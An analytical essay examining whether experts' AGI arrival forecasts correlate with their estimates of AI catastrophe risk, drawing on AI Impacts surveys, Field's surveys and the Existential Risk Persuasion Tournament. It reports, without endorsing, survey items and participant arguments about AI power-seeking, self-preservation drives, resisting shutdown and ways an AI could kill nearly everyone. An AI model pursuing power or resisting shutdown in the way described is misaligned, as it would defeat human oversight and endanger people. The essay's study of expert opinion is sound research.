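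A researcher who expects HLMI in 2100 could consistently call the alignment problem important and hard but not especially worth working on now, and leave the work to the next generation. Portfolio says that the arrival date determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. If timelines affect views on alignment, the effect should therefore be clearest in answers about the value of working on the problem now. Among respondents who think the problem equally important, those who expect HLMI earlier should see more value in working on it today. Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison.

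In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should prioritise safety research in general more than it currently does, up from 49% in 2016. This is compatible with the lukewarm answers about value, because respondents were judging priority relative to the present level, and the examples in the question included policy research and making algorithms easier for people to interpret.

The difficulty question only compares alignment with other problems in AI, which could distort a correlation with timelines. Suppose one researcher expects the field to solve its other major problems in 10 years and alignment in 15, while a second expects both to take 60 years. The first would answer "harder" and the second "as hard", although the first expects a solution to alignment 45 years sooner. People with short timelines probably think the rest of AI is relatively easy, so they could rate alignment as harder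 than average even if they were more hopeful about it in absolute terms.

Two other sets of questions in the 2023 survey come closer to an absolute measure. About 650 people rated how likely some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Grace and colleagues report that 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The only trait with a median below an even chance was "take actions to attain power". Of the 912 people who answered a separate question, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices.

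These questions avoid the comparison with other AI problems, but they fix a calendar date, so respondents' timelines can still affect their answers. A respondent who expects HLMI in 2035 imagines a far more capable system in 2043 than one who expects HLMI in 2080. The first may therefore give power-seeking a higher probability, even if the two agree about how hard alignment is.

### What separate distributions can and can't show

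The published summaries give little information about correlation, as a small example shows. Suppose five respondents give a 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75% chance of a dramatic speed-up two years after HLMI. The same five give a 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 27% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, in some order. The medians are 20% and 5%, and the mean risk is 9%, all as in the 2023 survey. These summaries don't show which person gave which risk estimate, so the table below pairs the two sets of answers in three ways.

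| Respondent | Chance of speed-up | Risk, first matching | Risk, second matching | Risk, third matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 27% | 2% |
| 5 | 75% | 27% | 2% | 1% |
| **Median** | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Mean** | 30% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| **Rank correlation with speed-up** | | +1 | 0 | −1 |

In the first matching, people who expect a faster takeoff are always more worried, and in the third they are always less worried. A chart of the risk estimates would look the same in all three matchings because the five estimates don't change.

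In 2023, 57% rated alignment as harder than other problems and 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Those shares add up to 115%, so if the people who answered the alignment question are typical of the whole sample, at least 15% and at most 57% hold both views. If the two views were unrelated, about 33% would hold both. The range is wide enough to fit a strong negative link, no link or an almost perfect positive one. For probabilities of at least 10%, which 38% of respondents gave, the overlap could be as low as zero.

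In the combined forecast, HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023, but the takeoff medians barely moved. If expecting HLMI sooner made people expect a faster takeoff, those medians should probably have risen. This too is weak evidence, because medians tend to stay at round numbers and the surveys reached different people.

The alignment answers and the HLMI date also changed at different times. Between 2016 and 2022, respondents came to see alignment as harder and more important, while the HLMI date moved by only one year. Between 2022 and 2023, the date came forward by 13 years, but the alignment answers kept the same pattern. Views on alignment seem to have changed more in step with long-run optimism, since the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022. The median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, so the shift reflects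 lower optimism more clearly than greater fear.

An analyst could measure the individual-level correlations in the released 2023 data, but less precisely than for dates and risk. If the software assigned the questions independently, about 185 people gave an HLMI date and also judged the feedback argument. With that many pairs, chance alone could produce an *r* of up to about 0.14 in either direction. The 2022 survey probably has more such pairs, about 240, because a larger share of respondents received the takeoff questions. Combining the two years would lower that limit to about 0.10.

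The long-run question is the best measure of risk to compare with the feedback question on takeoff, because nearly everyone answered it. About 290 people in 2023 should have answered both, so chance alone would usually produce a correlation within about 0.12 of zero. Both questions also assume that HLMI exists, so doubts about whether it will arrive can't create a correlation between them.

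## Smaller expert surveys that ask why experts disagree

The AI Impacts questionnaires record what researchers forecast but few of their reasons. Smaller studies have asked experts for those reasons, such as whether they think people could switch off an AI system that misbehaved. One of these studies reports individual-level correlations between beliefs, but none of the studies correlates expected arrival dates with estimates of risk.

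### From interviews to survey questions

In March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presenting standard arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival and asking for their views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used 42 of these interviews to design a survey. (P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI ends in extinction or something as bad, but Field reports no such probabilities.) A language model extracted the main objections and counterarguments from the transcripts, and Field turned the top nine into statements for people to rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

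This procedure kept the objections but no record of which ones came from the same interviewee. A list of the most common objections doesn't show whether, for example, interviewees who argued that AGI is far away also tended to argue that people could always turn it off.

Agreement in the interviews is also hard to compare with agreement in the survey, because an interviewee can accept an argument for distant future systems and reject it for current ones, while a survey respondent has to give one rating to a single sentence. The choice of material may matter too. According to Field, Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical texts written for their own field to more philosophical ones.

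### Who took part

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers at Cambridge ERA:AI, the fellowship programme that funded the survey. These fellows make up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

Fewer than 111 people seem to have answered many of the questions. Field reports that the sample was 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry professionals, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. These percentages fit a total of 86 people (57, 14, 8 and 7) but not 111. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of the eight rated the statements.

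The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and each profession's average rating, where 5 means "strongly agree". The last column divides the gap between safety researchers and academics by the standard deviation of the whole sample's answers.

| Statement | Agree | Safety | Academia | Industry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.0 |
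| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 0.9 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.0 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.4 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.2 |
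| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.3 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.1 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 0.7 |

Academics and industry professionals never differ by more than about 0.4 points, so the main divide is between safety researchers and everyone else. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers also found little difference between academia and industry in the small share who named existential risk as their main worry.

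Safety researchers were far more doubtful than academics that people could turn off a misbehaving AI system, but only slightly more likely to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

### Two outlooks, but not two counted groups

Field calculated the correlations between answers and linked two answers in a network if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to arise by chance. Five statements had the strongest links. Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" believe that AIs will be tools without goals, that people can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect self-preservation drives and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. According to Field, people with the tool outlook want AGI sooner and know less about AI safety, while people with the agent outlook are more likely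 to work in safety research.

The network groups statements rather than people, and Field doesn't say how many respondents held each outlook. The same pattern could appear if respondents lay along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most near the middle. The standard deviations of the five statements range from 1.0 to 1.3, below the 1.4 that would result if people chose evenly among the five options. That rules out two large camps at the extremes, but not one camp at "agree" and another at "disagree".

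At least 20% of respondents agreed with statements from both outlooks, since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

Part of the pattern may come from the wording. Agreeing with any of the three tool statements signals low concern, and agreeing with either of the agent statements signals high concern. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which would create positive correlations within each outlook even if the beliefs were unrelated. Field's question about when people want AGI doesn't ask for agreement, so it provides a check. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, and those who never wanted it built gave it 1.8. This gap of about 1.2 standard deviations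 suggests that the link between beliefs about control and wider attitudes to AI is real.

### When people expect AGI and when they want it

Field asked respondents when people *should* build AGI, defined in the survey as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ran from "never" through "eventually, but not soon" to "as fast as possible". Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Field writes that "36" industry professionals preferred rapid development, but this must mean 36%, or five people, because only about 14 took part.

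A "shorter timeline" in Field's results therefore means that someone wants AGI sooner, not that they expect it sooner, and these people were less concerned. The limited evidence on expected dates suggests that people who expect AGI early are more worried. Safety researchers were the least likely to call AGI too far away to worry about and the most likely to think that existing methods could produce it.

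Safety researchers and academics differed by about one standard deviation on both statements about how near AGI is. This is close to their gap of 1.2 on the off switch and larger than their gaps of 0.5 on whether AI will have goals and 0.3 on whether it will have self-preservation drives. With only seven safety researchers, each gap could easily be off by half a standard deviation, so the two professions may disagree as much about timing as about control. Field reports no arrival dates for the two outlooks, so we can't tell from these gaps between professions whether people who see AI as an agent expect AGI sooner than those who see it as a tool.

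The statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" is also a poor measure of when someone expects AGI. A person who expects AGI in 2070 but thinks preparation will take decades would disagree with the statement, and so would someone who expects AGI in 2030 but thinks it poses no danger. Because the statement mentions worry, responses to it would probably correlate with responses to other statements about risk even if expected arrival dates did not.

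### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to the main text, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

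Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with it. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated (r = −0.23). But this familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and in a sample this small, chance could produce a correlation of nearly 0.2.

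In Field's survey, 15% of respondents familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The familiar group had only about 20 to 25 people, so 15% is three or four of them, but the gap is still larger than chance would usually produce. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest, but chance could easily explain that difference.

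The safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. They were about 1.4 standard deviations less likely than academics to call the risks overstated. If they were also 1.4 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, the difference between the two groups alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17 (0.093 × 0.907 × 1.4 × 1.4, with the sign reversed). Field doesn't report the correlation without them, so it is unclear whether familiarity predicts concern among the other respondents.

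As with prior thought in the AI Impacts surveys, worry could come first and lead people to read the literature or take jobs in safety research. A taste for abstract argument could also lead people both to read the literature and to find it persuasive. Field cites the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an "engineering" approach, which starts from the failures of existing systems, and a "philosophy" approach, which reasons about very advanced ones.

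People can believe an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% expected the drives without really knowing the term. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could apply Field's reasoning about safety concepts and argue that concern comes from not knowing enough machine learning.

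Field's reading experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect because it randomly assigned each person one of four texts: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on the dangers of technology, Leopold Aschenbrenner on the near future of AI, or, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and the changes were similar across the four texts.

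This result is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance causes low concern. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the last third of the survey, and the reading took less than five minutes. A better test would teach the concepts to a random half of a larger group and ask both halves about risk some months later. It would be cheaper to ask people whether they became worried before or after they learned about the concepts, but that would rely on their memories.

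### Self-improvement and risk in the 2026 surveys

For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves. Such interviews can show how people reason about an intelligence explosion, but 25 people are too few to measure correlations, because chance alone could produce a correlation of nearly 0.4.

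A larger survey, by the news outlet Cybernews, covered arrival, self-improvement and risk in one questionnaire. It questioned 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Sandle's article on researchers who favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development almost certainly describes this survey. Playtech's Romanian press report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says 39.2% wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted to pause it temporarily, a total of 54.9%.

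Playtech reports that 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself, and another 21.4% expected it to be able to within two years. The survey defined AGI as a system that matches a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Field's definition is much more demanding, so the two surveys' answers about AGI aren't comparable.

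Neither Playtech nor the French trade publication Alliancy, in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, breaks down the answers to one question by the answers to another, so they don't show whether researchers who expect AGI or self-improvement sooner are more worried. The totals do limit how common some combinations of views can be.

Of the 103 researchers, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and at least 19 of them must also have thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Thinking a breakthrough is necessary therefore doesn't always mean expecting a long wait. Only six researchers thought superintelligence existed, while 27 thought AI could already improve itself, so at least 21 thought self-improvement had begun but had not yet produced superintelligence. Believing that AI can improve itself is not the same as expecting a fast takeoff.

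The wording of the risk question is also uncertain. Playtech reports that 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. On that wording, people who expect self-improvement to take decades should give low answers. Alliancy describes the 30.4% as finding the risk very credible if AI becomes able to improve itself, which sounds more like a conditional risk. If respondents also read the question in these two ways, a correlation between their answers and their timelines would be hard to interpret.

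Alliancy also reports that more than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. In Playtech's report, only 20.4% named misaligned AI as the greatest risk of the next ten years, while 37.9% chose human misuse and 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power. Since 56 people wanted to slow or pause development and only 21 put misalignment first, at least 35 of the 56 did not consider it the greatest risk. Support for a slowdown therefore does not reliably indicate how hard researchers think alignment is.

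## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to answer questions like those in the researcher surveys, defend their answers and try to change each other's minds. Both groups forecast when AGI would arrive and how likely AI was to kill much or nearly all of humanity.

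### How the tournament worked

The experts came from several fields, including AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. About 30 AI specialists answered the questions on AI risk, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. (Hadshar gives the sizes of the two groups the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered those questions, so there can't have been only 80.)

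The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams where they read each other's reasons, argued and revised their own forecasts. Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' answers well.

Tournaments cannot easily pay forecasters for accuracy when nobody will know the right answer for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to identify. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would typically answer,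 and those whose guesses came closest scored highest.

A participant might put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, and guess that the median is 0.5% among superforecasters and 4% among AI experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so both guesses would score well, and the participant's own 2% would not affect the score. The method assumes that if the others are also careful, the best way to guess their answer is to work out the most defensible one. It suits panels that work independently, but tournament participants talked to each other for months, so they could also score well by learning the others' views in discussion.

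The experts were not representative of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also quote dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

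### AGI dates beside AI risk

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. Participants forecast AGI by giving the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by a given year. They also gave a date for "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as an AI, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game in 100 hours of play. The table combines medians from Hadshar's account of the risk forecasts and Hadshar's companion post on timelines.

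| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, 50% date | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
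| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters did and gave higher risks at every deadline, so the group-level gap is in the direction people usually assume. But the groups differed much more on risk than on AGI's arrival. The experts' probability of AGI by 2100 was 1.2 times the superforecasters', while their probability of extinction by then was 7.9 times as high.

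The forecasts also come from different groups of people. Between 27 and 34 superforecasters answered the AGI and advanced AI questions, while 88 answered the risk questions. Only five AI experts gave a probability of AGI, and nine gave a date for advanced AI.

### How much of the gap AGI dates could explain

Dividing each group's dated risk by its probability of AGI gives a rough conditional risk. For extinction by 2100:

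superforecasters: 0.38% / 74.8% ≈ 0.5%

AI experts: 3% / 87% ≈ 3.4%

After the division, the experts' estimate is still 6.8 times the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters kept their own conditional risk but adopted the experts' AGI timelines, their extinction estimate would rise only from 0.38% to 0.44%. For timelines to explain the whole gap, the superforecasters would have had to put the probability of AGI by 2100 at about 11%.

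The same division works for the other deadlines. Each number in the next table is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome and deadline | Gap in risk | Gap in AGI probability | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 35 | 9 | 3.9 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 200 | 9 | 22 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 37 | 2.2 | 16 |
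| Extinction by 2100 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains more of the gap between the two groups' catastrophe forecasts for earlier deadlines. It explains a good deal of the gap for 2050 but matters much less for 2100, because both groups think AGI will probably exist by then. The figures for 2030 are less reliable because they depend on how people distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from one in a hundred thousand.

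The superforecasters and experts also disagree slightly about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives the chance that an AI catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Most of the 7.9-fold gap in their forecasts of extinction by 2100 comes from disagreement about whether AGI would lead to a catastrophe, which accounts for a factor of 4.8. Whether AGI arrives accounts for a factor of 1.2, and whether a catastrophe becomes extinction accounts for 1.4.

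One objection is that this division treats AGI arriving in 2099 as being as dangerous as AGI arriving in 2040. If each year with AGI adds some risk, people who expect AGI earlier should give higher risks by 2100, even if they agree about the risk per year. Linear interpolation between the AGI probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 gives an expected 26 years with AGI before 2100 for the superforecasters and 39 for the experts. If each of those years carried the same small risk, the experts' estimate should be 1.5 times the superforecasters'. That is more than 1.2, but it still leaves a more than fivefold difference unexplained.

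These calculations are only a rough guide, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median person's conditional risk. Suppose three people give AGI a 10%, 80% and 90% chance, and extinction a 1%, 0.1% and 4.5% chance, respectively. The median extinction estimate divided by the median AGI estimate is 1.25%. But their own conditional risks are 10%, 0.125% and 5%, with a median of 5%, four times as high. Because one of the medians being divided comes from five AI experts and the other from 29, an error of that size is quite possible. A sevenfold error in the direction that would remove the gap is less likely.

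### Asking for the conditional risk

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a survey that asked directly for their estimates of conditional risk. They answered individually between November 2022 and February 2023 and were not paid for accuracy. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this period, a month after the tournament forecasts closed on 31 October, so the release may have influenced some of the survey answers.

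The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such a substitute would. It defined transformative AI as AI that leads to a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

| Median answer | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (23) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
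| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

In the tournament, the superforecasters who took this survey had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the AI experts had put it at 2%. Their new answers fit those estimates quite well. The probability of AGI by 2070 times the risk of extinction by 2100 if it arrives is 0.13% for the superforecasters and 1.2% for the experts, about 60% of the tournament estimate in both groups. The remainder could come from AGI after 2070 or from weaker systems. In these answers, AGI's arrival accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the gap between the groups, and the danger after arrival for a factor of 6. The calculation with years of exposure also gave a factor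 of 1.5 for arrival.

Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate and barely changes the experts'. If the medians are a fair guide, superforecasters place about two thirds of the risk more than thirty years after AGI arrives, and experts about a seventh. So the groups also disagree about how soon a disaster would follow AGI, which is more a question of takeoff speed than of timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a further study of the disagreement in 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants.

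However, the conditional question asked for "the probability of human extinction" by 2100 without naming AI as the cause. The answers, 1% and 6%, equal the tournament medians for extinction from all causes, though that 6% median comes from experts of every field. Taken literally, the answers would mean that AGI adds nothing to the total risk. Participants probably interpreted the question as asking about extinction caused by AI, since it began by assuming AGI. But Hadshar's conclusion that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their estimate of AI extinction risk once they assume AGI depends on that interpretation.

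In the answers on transformative AI, by contrast, arrival accounts for a factor of 3.9 and the danger after it for a factor of 3, so the groups disagree slightly more about whether explosive growth will happen than about what it would lead to. But these answers are too inconsistent to support much. The same survey also asked for the probability that output would ever grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, which is the same event with thirty more years to happen. The superforecasters' median was 3%, compared with 3.8% for transformative AI by 2070, and the AI experts' was 5%, compared with 15%. If the same people answered both questions, as the matching numbers of respondents suggest, some of them contradicted themselves. Presumably the phrase "transformative AI" led them to give a higher number than a plain question about economic growth did.

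### Correlations between individuals

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that risk estimates were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons. The announcement doesn't give the size of this correlation. Neither the announcement nor Hadshar's posts give a correlation coefficient between forecast AGI dates and estimates of AI risk.

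The institute has released the raw data, so an analyst could calculate a correlation. The tournament questions would give weak evidence, because at most 47 people gave a probability of AGI by 2100, and chance can produce an *r* of nearly 0.3 in a sample of that size. The follow-up survey would be better, because 137 superforecasters and experts gave an AGI probability. If they all answered the conditional question too, a correlation above 0.17 would be hard to attribute to chance.

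People who give higher estimates of AI risk also tend to give higher estimates of other risks, which makes any correlation between AGI dates and AI risk harder to interpret. A person's AGI date is a poor explanation for why they also fear pandemics. Some people may give larger numbers for every disaster, either because they see the world as fragile or because they are less comfortable with very small probabilities. An analyst could check this by testing whether the correlation between AGI dates and AI risk holds among people who give similar estimates for nuclear war.

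The group figures suggest that this general tendency is strong. In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratios between their extinction forecasts were similar. According to one reader of the announcement, the full report gives median probabilities of nuclear extinction by 2100 of 0.55% among domain experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. The experts' median was 7.4 times as high, compared with 7.9 times for extinction from AI and 6 times for extinction from all causes (6% and 1%). The gap on AI therefore looks ordinary for extinction, and AGI dates can't explain the similar gap on nuclear weapons. AI does stand out for catastrophes, where the experts' estimate was 5.6 times as high as the superforecasters', compared with 2.2 times for catastrophes of every kind (20% and 9%).

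Part of the general gap between experts and superforecasters could come from how people handle small probabilities. The experiment in which answers fell by six orders of magnitude after participants saw examples of rare events was part of the same research project, but its participants were members of the public. An employee of the institute, commenting below the announcement, expects a smaller effect for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter replies that an effect so large could still matter even if it were much smaller in those groups. If it is smaller for superforecasters than for experts, it could inflate every ratio between the two groups' forecasts.

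The clearest published evidence on how near-term timelines relate to worry comes from comparing the participants most and least concerned about AI. The full report, in a passage that a commenter quotes, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the two groups. This counts against the idea that worry about AI mostly reflects an expectation of faster progress over the next few years. The groups could still disagree about the 2040s, which the short-run indicators don't cover.

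### Links in the participants' own arguments

The team summaries show that some participants connected their forecasts of AI arrival and catastrophe. Hadshar lists whether advanced AI would arrive in time as one of the two core arguments about AI risk. One team explained low extinction estimates by noting that extinction would probably require AGI, which many experts doubt existing methods can produce. On another team, members with higher catastrophe estimates pointed to the speed of recent progress.

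Some participants linked takeoff speed to alignment, arguing that self-improving AI could become very capable very suddenly, that people would then have only a few attempts at aligning it, and that it would be hard to stay in control. Others expected AI systems to help with safety research, or regulators to keep AI away from critical systems.

The other core argument was about how an AI could kill nearly everyone. Sceptics thought the logistics would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants answered that there are many possible means, including engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. Two people who both expect AGI in 2045 can disagree about this, which helps explain why dividing by the probability of AGI removes so little of the gap.

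### Predicting other people's answers

In both groups, participants who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The table shows the medians by 2100 for the fifth of each group with the highest reciprocal scores.

| Median by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth (16) | All AI experts | Top fifth (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
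| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Among the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts, the ratio between the groups' extinction estimates falls from 7.9 to 2.7, and the ratio for catastrophe falls from 5.6 to 1.6. If this skill is a sign of good judgement in general, the result favours the lower estimates. Hadshar notes some evidence that it goes with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the same is true over decades. The top fifth of experts is also only five people.

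Superforecasters beat the experts at predicting the two groups' forecasts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other, so their advantage may come from familiarity rather than greater skill.

The scoring could also produce the pattern by itself, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 20%, and leans towards that figure when guessing the group medians, will guess too high for both superforecasters and experts. Someone who puts it at 0.5% will be nearly right about the superforecasters and too low only for the experts. People with high estimates would then tend to score lower even if they had better reasons for their estimates.

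### Few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill with probabilities, and the two groups would converge on good estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes this plan and notes that the groups did not converge. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" during the tournament. According to the institute, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

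Several participants blamed the format in their comments on the announcement. They argued in written threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten the details. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. Commenters often suggested smaller teams and live conversation. These are the recollections of a few people who chose to comment, but they make it plausible that the results reflect the format as much as the arguments.

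Many of the experts also dropped out. Those who left may have differed from those who stayed, so a change in the experts' median forecast between the first and last stages could reflect departures as well as persuasion.

The tournament did not test whether timelines drive risk estimates, because discussion changed neither much. If people had changed their AGI dates, whether or not their risk estimates changed too, that would have been evidence about cause and effect. The disagreement persisted through more than an exchange of a few facts, which is unsurprising if it concerns what AGI would do once it exists.

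The two groups agreed more about priorities. When the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the main risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they put nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their estimate for AI. They may have thought that AI was short of money and attention. Spending preferences are therefore a poor substitute for risk estimates in studies of how forecasts correlate.

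### What the first resolved questions show

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the details. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that trends will continue.

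On the AI questions, however, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
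| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and this made their forecasts less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the cost of green hydrogen. They had expected faster change than the superforecasters on AI too, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

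It is reasonable to conclude that the superforecasters' AGI dates were too late, although four results are limited evidence and benchmark performance is very different from AGI. This only weakly implies that their risk estimates were too low. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' AGI probabilities, their extinction estimate would rise from 0.38% to between 0.44% and 0.57%, depending on whether the danger grows with the number of years after AGI. For the estimate to go much higher, they would have to change their minds about the effects of AGI.

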